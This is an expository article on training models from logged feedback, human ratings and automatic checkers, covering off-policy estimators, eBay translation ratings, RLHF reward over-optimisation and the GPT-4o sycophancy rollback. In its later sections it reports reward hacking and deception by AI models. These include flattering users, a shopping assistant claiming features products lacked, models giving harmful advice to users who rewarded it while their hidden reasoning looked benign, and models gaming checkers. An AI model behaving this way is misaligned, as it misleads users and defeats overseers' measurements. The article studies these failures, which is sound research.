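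Short logs are rarely so representative. With five As, four Bs and one C, the estimate is 0.73, which is impossible because no output scores above 0.7. The weights in this log average 1.2, when they should average 1. Dividing the estimate by their average lowers it to 0.61. The result is a weighted average of the scores in the log, so it can't fall outside their range. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, recommend this correction for training as well as evaluation.

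Subtracting a baseline b from each score also reduces the error. The estimate of the expected score is then b plus the average of (p/p₀)(s − b). Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, in a large log, using the best baseline is at least as accurate as normalising the weights. In the example, the variance per logged output is 0.476 with plain weights, 0.049 with normalised weights and 0.026 with the best baseline (b = 0.75).

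### When the old system never explores

These estimates work only if the old system has some chance of producing every output that the new one might produce. A system that always shows its most likely output breaks this condition. In the example it would always show A, so every logged probability is one and the log contains nothing about B or C. The weight on A is 0.2/1, and the estimate for the new system is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 instead of 0.58. Normalising doesn't help, because it gives 0.4 for any policy that can produce A.

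Over a log of n different inputs, the plain estimate becomes

(1/n) Σ s_t p(y_t|x_t),

where y_t is the output shown for input x_t. If all the scores are positive, the learner can maximise this by giving every logged output a probability of one, including the bad ones. Suppose the log has three translations with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The estimate is highest, at 0.5, when the new system copies all three. If the learner minimises losses instead, the best value is zero, which it reaches by avoiding all three, including the good one.

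Exploration alone doesn't prevent this. In an example by Swaminathan and Joachims, the inputs are the numbers from 1 to k, and the old system answers each with a random number from that range. An answer that repeats the input scores 2, and any other answer scores 1. If no input occurs twice in the log, a policy that copies the logged answers gets a weight of k on each one. With k = 1,000, its estimated score is at least 1,000, though no policy can have a true score above 2.

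Normalising makes the weight of each logged output depend on the probabilities of the others. In the log of three translations, giving every translation probability 1 still gives an estimate of 0.5, but reducing the probability of the worst one to 0.1 raises the estimate to (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2.1 = 0.67. The learner can now increase the estimate by making bad outputs less likely.

Normalising the estimate leaves a weaker form of the problem. Lawrence and colleagues prove that the normalised estimate reaches its maximum when at least one of the highest-scoring outputs keeps some probability and all lower-scoring ones have none. The translation that scored 0.5 would lose all its probability, even if its source sentence was hard and no better translation exists. The estimate also does not depend on where the freed probability goes, so the new system may replace a mediocre translation with a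 worse one. Stopping training early limits the damage.

A reward model addresses the problem more directly, because it can score outputs that the log doesn't contain. The learner then maximises

(1/n) Σ [ (s_t − ŝ_t) w_t + Σ ŝ(x_t,y) p(y|x_t) ],

where ŝ is the predicted score, w_t is the normalised weight and the inner sum runs over possible outputs y. The second term is the new policy's expected predicted score, and the first corrects for prediction errors on the logged outputs.

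Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested these methods on logs of most-likely translations, using BLEU scores against hidden references as feedback. The table gives results on test data.

| Method | TED talks, German–English | News, French–English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting system (BLEU) | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Normalised weights | +0.67 | +0.94 |
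| Normalised weights and reward model | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| The same, with the model's influence tuned | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuning on reference translations | +2.82 | +2.81 |

Logging sampled translations instead of the most likely ones raised the best TED gain only from 2.02 to 2.09. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that varied inputs take the place of exploration. The same German word appears in many sentences, and the system translates it differently depending on the words around it, so the log still contains alternative translations of words and phrases that can be compared.

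This probably worked well because the models had only 12 or 14 parameters, so anything learned from one sentence affected all the others. In their eBay study, Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the news experiment with a neural system. Normalising the weights brought no improvement and the reward model added 0.65 BLEU, while training on references added 4.93. They also had to normalise over small batches, because recomputing the weights for the whole log at every update would have taken too much computation.

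### Star ratings on eBay

The eBay study applied these methods to real feedback. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site saw product titles that the company's system had translated from English. When they hovered over a title, they saw the original and a prompt to rate the translation out of five stars. This produced the 148,000 ratings of about 69,000 titles.

To check the ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues had three bilingual annotators rate 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers'. Three others judged whether they agreed with 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings. By majority vote, they accepted 42.3%, mostly high ratings, and tended to reject the low ones.

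The annotators' ratings were an imperfect standard. Their agreement on the five-star task, corrected for chance, was only 0.12, although this measure treats four stars and five stars as complete disagreement. In one case, shoppers gave a translated title for bean seeds one star, while the annotators gave it 4.66 on average. The translation had left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from the purple variety to the green one, so the shoppers had some reason to rate it poorly.

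The next table shows the researchers' results from training a neural system on the logs. The system had never seen product titles before. "Imitation" means treating logged translations as references. Query recall is the share of a shopper's search words that appear in the translated title.

| Training | BLEU | Query recall (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 28.38 | 45.96 |
| Star ratings as scores | 28.19 | – |
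| The same ratings, shuffled at random | 28.19 | – |
| Star ratings and a reward model | 28.41 | – |
| Imitation of all rated titles | 34.47 | 62.92 |
| Imitation of five-star titles only | 34.35 | – |
| Imitation of an equally large random selection | 34.16 | – |
| Imitation of all clicked titles | 34.39 | 63.21 |
| Imitation of clicked titles, with scores for search words | 34.52 | 68.12 |

Training on the real star ratings did no better than training on shuffled ones. Adding a reward model raised the predicted rating from 53.9 to 55.4 but didn't improve BLEU, because the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with ratings it hadn't been trained on. Training on the logged title translations as if they were correct gained six points, but using only the five-star titles was no better than using titles regardless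 of rating. The gain came from imitating eBay's production system, which already translated titles well.

To find out whether the algorithms were at fault, Kreutzer and colleagues ran a simulation with 62,000 titles that had reference translations. They logged the starting system's most likely translation of each title and used its BLEU score as the feedback. Learning with normalised weights now raised BLEU by 1.81 points, and adding a reward model brought the gain to 2.73. With the scores shuffled, BLEU fell slightly, to 28.20. The methods could therefore learn from a log without exploration if the scores were good.

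The simulation differed in its log as well as its scores, since its log came from the system being trained and the real one came from a different, better system. But the result with shuffled stars suggests that the ratings were also a problem. In the reliability study, Kreutzer and colleagues blamed the failure on unreliable ratings. Random error is probably only part of the explanation, because the simulated systems of Nguyen and colleagues kept about 70% of their gain at the full level of human noise, while the eBay ratings produced no gain at all. The shoppers' ratings may have been much noisier than those crowd workers' ratings, but the shoppers may also have been rating something other than the translation, such as the product, its picture or the purchase, and collecting more ratings wouldn't correct that.

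### Search words as feedback

The study also used feedback from eBay's search engine. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the query. After removing cases in which the query translation or the search had probably gone wrong, the researchers had 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection.

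A click alone gives little information about the wording of a translated title, so the score came from the shopper's search query. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock). The system translated the query correctly, but when it translated the title into Spanish, it rendered "lock" as "cerradura", the lock on a door. The scoring rule gives credit for each word in a translation that matches a word in the query, so it favours "candado". The query serves as a fragment of a reference translation written by the shopper, and the rule can use it to score any candidate, including ones that nobody has seen.

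Scores for search words raised query recall from 63% to 68%, above the 65% of eBay's own logged translations. The study describes this feedback as a success, which is fair for the choice of search terms, but the scores added only 0.13 BLEU. Nearly all of the six-point BLEU gain came from imitation.

The score also covers only the words that shoppers type. Without imitation, the system would have learned to output only the query. Even with imitation, one title for men's and women's shoe boxes gained the word "para" ("for") from the query and lost the word for women. In another title, the system correctly learned to call make-up brushes "brochas", but translated foundation, the cosmetic, as "fundación", which means a charitable institution.

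### Asking about parts of an answer

A more specific question can produce a more useful score. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) worked with a parser that turns English questions into queries for OpenStreetMap, a geographical database. For "How many hotels are there in Paris?", the database lists 951 hotels. A user who sees this number can't tell whether it is right, and few people can read the query language.

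The researchers therefore converted each query into a form made up of short statements, such as the town, the kind of place and the type of question. Users marked whether each statement matched the question. For "how many towns north of Heidelberg", one form listed the direction as "South". This mistake is obvious on the form, though the resulting number would have looked plausible.

Nine people judged 995 queries, spending an average of 16.4 seconds on each, about four and a half hours in total. A program then turned each judgement into a score for the corresponding parts of the query. The table shows the gains in F1 over a starting value of 57.45. F1 combines the share of all questions that the parser answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct. The simulated feedback came from comparing each query with the correct one.

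| Training | 995 human-judged queries | 22,765 simulated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fully correct queries treated as references | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| One score per query | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| One score per query, normalised | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| A score for each part | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| A score for each part, normalised | +0.99 | +6.96 |

For the normalised versions, Lawrence and Riezler made whole-log weights practical to compute by recalculating the total only a few times per pass, with slightly outdated parameters. With human feedback, scoring parts gave a small but consistent advantage. A learner with one score per query can use only the 531 queries that were entirely correct, while one with a score for each part can also learn from the correct parts of the other 464.

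The form turned the score into a judgment of whether the parser had understood the question, which users could make without knowing anything about the hotels of Paris. The form displays database labels clearly, and the new parser improved mostly by correcting them. It had corrected a label in 90% of the test questions that it got right and the old parser got wrong, for example by looking for florists instead of land used for retail.

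The form can't easily reveal an omission, because it lists only what the query contains. If the parser had left out the direction from Heidelberg, every remaining statement could have been correct. A user would have to notice the missing line and would have no box to tick for it.

### Accepted code suggestions

Coding assistants now collect feedback fast enough to avoid some of the problems of old logs. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a summary of Cursor's work, Cursor trains Tab with the policy gradient and takes one and a half to two hours to release a model and collect its feedback. The feedback therefore comes from nearly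 the same policy as the one being trained, so the weights p/p₀ stay close to one.

The model also learns when to make no suggestion. It should show one only if the probability of acceptance exceeds a target q. A simple score with this effect is 1 − q for an accepted suggestion, −q for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. A suggestion that is accepted with probability a has an expected score of a(1 − q) − (1 − a)q = a − q, which is positive only when a exceeds q.

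C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported the release of a new Tab model on September 12, 2025. By Cursor's own figures, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative and programmers made the same number of requests, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mainly stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected. This helps programmers concentrate, but the figures don't show that the accepted code got better.

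Acceptance is also an imprecise measure of whether a suggestion was useful. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the idea in which pressing Tab counts as acceptance, and making another edit or not pressing Tab within ten seconds counts as rejection. A suggestion that a programmer accepts and deletes a minute later still gets the full score, while a correct suggestion that the programmer spends eleven seconds checking counts as rejected. The company wants working code, but errors in accepted code may not appear until long after the score has been used in training.

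Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, another of its coding models, according to the news report *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*. Each cycle takes about five hours, and Cursor tests the updated model on its own benchmark before releasing it. The test could catch a model that users like but that writes worse code, if the benchmark measures that difference.

### Follow-up messages

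Chatbot users often reveal what they thought of an answer in their next message. They may ask for clarification, point out a mistake or rephrase the request. Like a search query, such a message can contain information about what the answer should have been, which a star rating cannot.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied these messages in WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of conversations between people and language models. They tested whether a model learns more from the content of the feedback than from only whether it was positive or negative. Using the content helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on the longer and more complex questions in WildBench. In their title, they call the feedback "noisy as a learning signal".

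Follow-up messages are hard to interpret partly because they depend on the user as well as on the answer. "Make it shorter" may mean that the answer was too long, or that the user needs a second version for another purpose. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain, so silence doesn't show that the answer was correct.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method for training models on users' conversation histories and their comments in ordinary language. The method clearly outperformed strong baselines in tests of performance for individual users, and the comments also helped on reasoning tasks. Conversation histories are well suited to personalization because they show what a particular person tends to want. The researchers expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users, but their experiments used only a fixed set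 of conversations.

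## Human approval as the score for language models

Comments and ratings from chatbot users are hard to interpret, so developers usually begin with judgements from paid annotators and train a reward model to predict them. The language model then learns from the predictions. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits the bandit setting because the reward model gives one score for the whole response. The usual learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, is a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

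The score measures human approval, which is used as a proxy for quality. It can be misleading because the reward model mispredicts what people would approve of, or because people approve of bad responses. A more accurate reward model makes fewer mispredictions, but it still gives high scores to bad responses that people approve of.

### Over-optimisation of a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from a reward model's mispredictions. Asking people to judge responses throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators and treated its score as the true objective. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million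 to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labeled pairs.

Responses from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters were then optimised for a proxy's score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

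Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. They found that these formulas fit the gain R in gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a controls the early gain and b the later decline, and each method has its own values for both. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The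 reinforcement learning formula probably fails very near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger reward models were more robust. With reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same for every proxy size, while b shrank steadily as the proxy grew. In an invented example where a is 1, a larger proxy that lowers b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and the KL divergence at the peak from 7.4 to 20. The developer gets a better model and can train for longer before the gold score starts to fall. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started at a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

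Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores would still raise the gold score, but more slowly. It would rise half as fast as the proxy score if the noise and the gold score had equal variance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. It would then rank responses in the wrong order, as in the earlier three-output example, where raters overrate a bad output.

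The gold model defined quality in this experiment, so the results don't cover cases where annotators approve of bad responses. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, so the measured decline could differ from the real one.

### What later measurements add

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this pattern of rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also appears in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence,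 fitted about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, once there were more than about 2,000, but found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold score is at most

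σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, σ is the standard deviation of gold scores, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. With little data, the logarithm is the smaller term, and a larger K doesn't raise the limit. It only gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%, and doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M in place of √(log M) fitted almost as well, so the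 exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

These experiments selected or reweighted responses from the starting model and involved no human raters or reinforcement learning. The pairs also came from the starting model, and the theory assumes that nobody chooses them based on their quality. The slow growth therefore applies to collecting more of the same kind of data. Ratings of a policy's newest outputs could help more, because they cover responses that the starting model rarely produces. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives a reason to expect this, arguing that performance depends more on the score's accuracy among the best responses, which a successful policy ends up producing, than on its overall accuracy.

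### A penalty for leaving the starting model

RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model has seen similar responses. For one prompt, with p₀ as the starting policy, the learner maximises

Σ p(y) s(y) − β KL(p‖p₀),

where β is the weight of the penalty. In practice, the learner subtracts β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) from the score of each sampled response. A response that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β.

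The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting p* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(p‖p*). The policy affects only the second term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p equals p*.

In the wrong-order example, raters give the worst output, C, a score of 0.8 and the best output, B, a score of 0.7. The table shows the best policy for several values of β.

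| β | A | B | C | Observed score | Target score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.466 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.473 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.414 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.273 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first, but weakening it too far does harm. C's observed score is 0.1 higher than B's, which multiplies the odds of C against B by exp(0.1/β). This factor is 1.1 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.05. The observed score rises all the way down the table, so a developer can't use it to choose β.

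The best value of β raises the target score very little, to 0.473, while the unpenalised policy gradient in the earlier example reached 0.56 before declining. The policy gradient favoured B at first because B was more common than C, but the formula for p* multiplies C's probability by more than B's at every β. At its peak target score, the unpenalised policy had a KL divergence of about 0.53. The penalised optimum at the same divergence has a slightly higher observed score, 0.70 compared with 0.69, but a target score of only 0.45.

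Gao and colleagues saw something similar, though milder. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score, which it affected much as stopping early did. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), however, a well-tuned KL penalty kept training stable, while an alternative that rewards varied output without reference to the starting model could over-optimise. Under that alternative, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at KL divergences where smaller and larger models from the same family did not immediately collapse, so a limit that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

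*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) omits the KL penalty in both of its main training set-ups but reduces the scores of very long responses. The reduction starts at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and grows steadily to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. This blocks one known way of exploiting a score, whereas the KL penalty discourages all changes, good or bad.

### When rare errors are enormous

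The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose one response in a million gets a score that is 1,000 too high. A policy that produces it once in a thousand responses gains about 1 in expected score, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. If an error of a million occurs once in a trillion responses, raising its frequency to one in a million also gains about 1, with a KL divergence of just 0.000013. Larger errors allow the same gain with a smaller KL divergence, so a policy can reach any observed score with almost no penalty. The quality of its responses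 does not improve, because nearly all of them stay the same.

With a light tail, extreme errors are too rare for this to work. If an error of 1,000 has a starting probability of exp(−1,000), raising that probability to 1 in 1,000 requires a KL divergence of about 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without bound.

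The doubtful assumption is independence, which they say real reward models seem to violate. The three-output example shows why independence matters. Its errors are small and bounded, but the largest one falls on a bad output, and weakening the penalty still ruins the policy. Light tails rule out the catastrophic case, but ordinary over-optimisation is still possible.

The researchers found little sign of heavy tails in their tests. A reward model with 7 billion parameters gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the expected score by only about 0.02. They checked just two reward models, and others could behave differently. A score with fixed limits, such as a star rating, can't have an unbounded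 error.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A KL penalty and a better reward model both address errors in predicting human approval. Neither corrects the score when people approve of the wrong thing. This appears to have happened with an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

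OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because they can favour agreeable answers.

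User ratings can be a useful signal, but giving them too much weight can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Suppose the candid answer gets 0.6 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users, while the flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.8. If the developer adds user ratings with a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.66. With a weight of 0.5, the candid answer scores 0.85 and the flattering one 0.90.

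The tests before release had the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the model because the user data was positive. It later said this was the wrong decision.

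The episode doesn't establish how much of the change the thumbs signal caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment, a week after the release. OpenAI did not report training the same update with and without the thumbs signal, which would be needed to isolate the cause. The episode does show that a model can do well on user approval and the usual tests while getting worse in a way its developer considers serious enough to withdraw it.

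### What simulated users show about cause

The training experiments by Williams and colleagues have the controls that the GPT-4o case lacks, but their users were language models. The starting model almost always behaved well, except in some cases where it advised users about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. It also appeared in models from a second family, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

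The trained model treated users who rewarded harmful advice differently from the rest. When the researchers presented the same user twice and changed only the description of the user's character, the model's advice changed too. So within the simulation, training on exploitable ratings caused the behaviour, and information about the user determined which users it affected.

The researchers assumed that some users would reward harmful encouragement, so their result depends on such users existing. A test with real people would be expensive, and giving them harmful advice would raise ethical problems.

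The behaviour is also hard to catch. The safety examples that failed to prevent the harmful advice still improved the model's results on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning where users couldn't see it. In that reasoning, the model almost always described the harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer looking for openly bad intentions would usually have found none.

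### Combining reward models and collecting new ratings

One remedy for prediction errors is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the learner combines, for example by taking their average or minimum. Suppose three models all give B 0.7 but give C 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. C's average is 0.43 and its minimum is 0.2, so B ranks first either way. If all three models overrate fluent mistranslations such as C, its average and minimum both stay near 0.8, and C still ranks above B.

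*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ensembles with collecting new ratings. A gold model with 7 billion parameters again stood in for the annotators, and the policy had 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy responded to 1,000 prompts, the gold model chose between the responses, and a new reward model was trained on those choices.

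New ratings worked well. With the first round's reward model, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL divergences. The best results came from training each reward model on the data from every round so far. Part of that advantage came from the larger dataset, but a reward model trained only on the newest round's data also did much better than the first one, so it matters how recent the ratings are as well as how many there are.

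The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. Under their formula, the gold score rises by b·d·log k when a policy covers a fixed total distance d in k rounds, so the second round adds 0.69·b·d and the fourth adds 0.29·b·d.

Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable approach in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. A policy that continued from the previous round kept the faults it had learned there, and better ratings did not fix them. In the third and fourth rounds, its average gold score never rose above zero. This suggests that a developer who discovers over-optimisation should correct the score and also return to an earlier version of the model.

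Averaging the reward models from different rounds brought no significant gain over using the newest one alone. Taking the lowest score worked better with larger reward models, and by the fourth round both kinds of ensemble performed nearly as well as pooling all the data. Ensembles need no extra ratings but require more computation, because every model has to score every response. In these experiments they were a reasonable substitute for pooling the data only when the individual reward models were fairly capable.

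### Scores split by criterion

A rubric splits the score into separate criteria. For a medical question, a judge model might check whether the answer names the likely cause, mentions the warning signs and says when to see a doctor. The learner usually still receives a single combined number, but a developer can see which criteria contributed to it.

Rubric scores can also be over-optimised. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that policies tested outside their training domain show the same rise and decay that Gao and colleagues found. Its remedy leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the policy can't depend on any one of them. This should help when a single criterion is flawed, but less when the judge has a general weakness, such as a bias toward confident language, because that affects every criterion.

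*RubricArmor* (2026) describes other recent studies in which policies learned to satisfy the wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers fell, and exploited hidden biases in the judge. *RubricArmor* tries to repair the rubric before training, which could complement dropping criteria during training. Neither approach can add a criterion that the rubric's author didn't think of, so a developer still needs some judgements of whole responses.

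### Asking for the judgement later

If people approve of the wrong response because they don't yet know its consequences, the developer can ask them later. OpenAI moved in this direction after the GPT-4o update, saying in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested later judgement with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $125 when the cheapest suitable product was $100 gave 0.8.

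The researchers used a language model to play the shoppers during training. When the simulated shopper rated the assistant right after the conversation, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked, such as an 8K screen. When the simulated shopper learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the assistant, both satisfaction and utility rose. The simulation determined the outcome independently of what the assistant had said, so the assistant could not improve its score by raising false hopes.

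Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, each of whom used one of them in an invented shopping task.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on later judgements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People's immediate ratings were nearly the same for an assistant that misled them and one that helped them. A trial based on such ratings, like the one before the GPT-4o release, would not have revealed the difference. Immediate ratings correlated with people's actual utility for the assistant trained on later judgements, but the study found no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. This fits the idea that training on a rating can destroy its value as a measurement.

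Of the remedies, this one brings the clearest improvement, partly because a buyer can check a screen's resolution as soon as the product arrives. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to have an effect, and many other things may also influence the outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not capture such effects.

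## Automatic checkers that sometimes score wrongly

In mathematics and programming, developers can score language models without human judgment, because an answer key or a test suite gives a mark of 1 or 0 at almost no cost. If a mark of 1 always meant the solution was right, the observed score would again equal the target score. Some developers have assumed that a mark of 1 is always correct. *Checking the Checkers* cites one training method whose inventors called exact answer matching unhackable.

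### Where the mark differs from the goal

Answer matchers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. For example, a matcher may reject "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based matchers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder problem set. The matchers missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

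Test suites more often accept wrong programs. A sorting function that drops duplicates will pass if no test list contains a duplicate. *Checking the Checkers* examined tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. On 28.5% of them, an automated search found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Adding tests can create the opposite error. When a language model wrote new tests to catch such repairs, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

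The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes another approach, which is to generate several candidate tests for each task and keep those with the most agreement in a majority vote. This should remove isolated mistakes, but not a misreading of the task that the models share.

Final-answer checks also accept right answers reached by wrong reasoning, for example when two mistakes cancel out. Accepting such an answer is an error only if the developer cares about the reasoning. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule predicted. After training, one model listed the labels case by case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles instead of finding a rule.

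A language model used as the checker can recognise answers in unexpected forms, but it may also accept more wrong ones. The table gives error rates collected in *Checking the Checkers*. The last column is the factor 1 − f − m, where f is the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate.

| Checker | False positives | False negatives | 1 − f − m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules, on competition problems (MATH-500) | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
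| Language model, on the same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| A mathematical reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

### What random errors cost

If a checker's error rates are constant, its mistakes shrink the average update without changing its direction. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the average update keeps 70% of its size. In group methods that divide by the standard deviation of the scores, the shrinkage also depends on how many responses are correct. With the same error rates and a large group, the update keeps 70% of its size if half the responses are correct, but 56% if only one in ten is.

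The factor describes the average update, not its noise. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, a checker with the same error rates accepts 0.8% of all responses correctly and 9.9% wrongly, so only 7% of the accepted responses are right. A checker with no false positives and 30% false negatives has the same factor of 0.7, but every response it accepts is right. This difference may explain why false positives did more damage in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments. With a factor of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did, compared with 20.8 for marks without errors.

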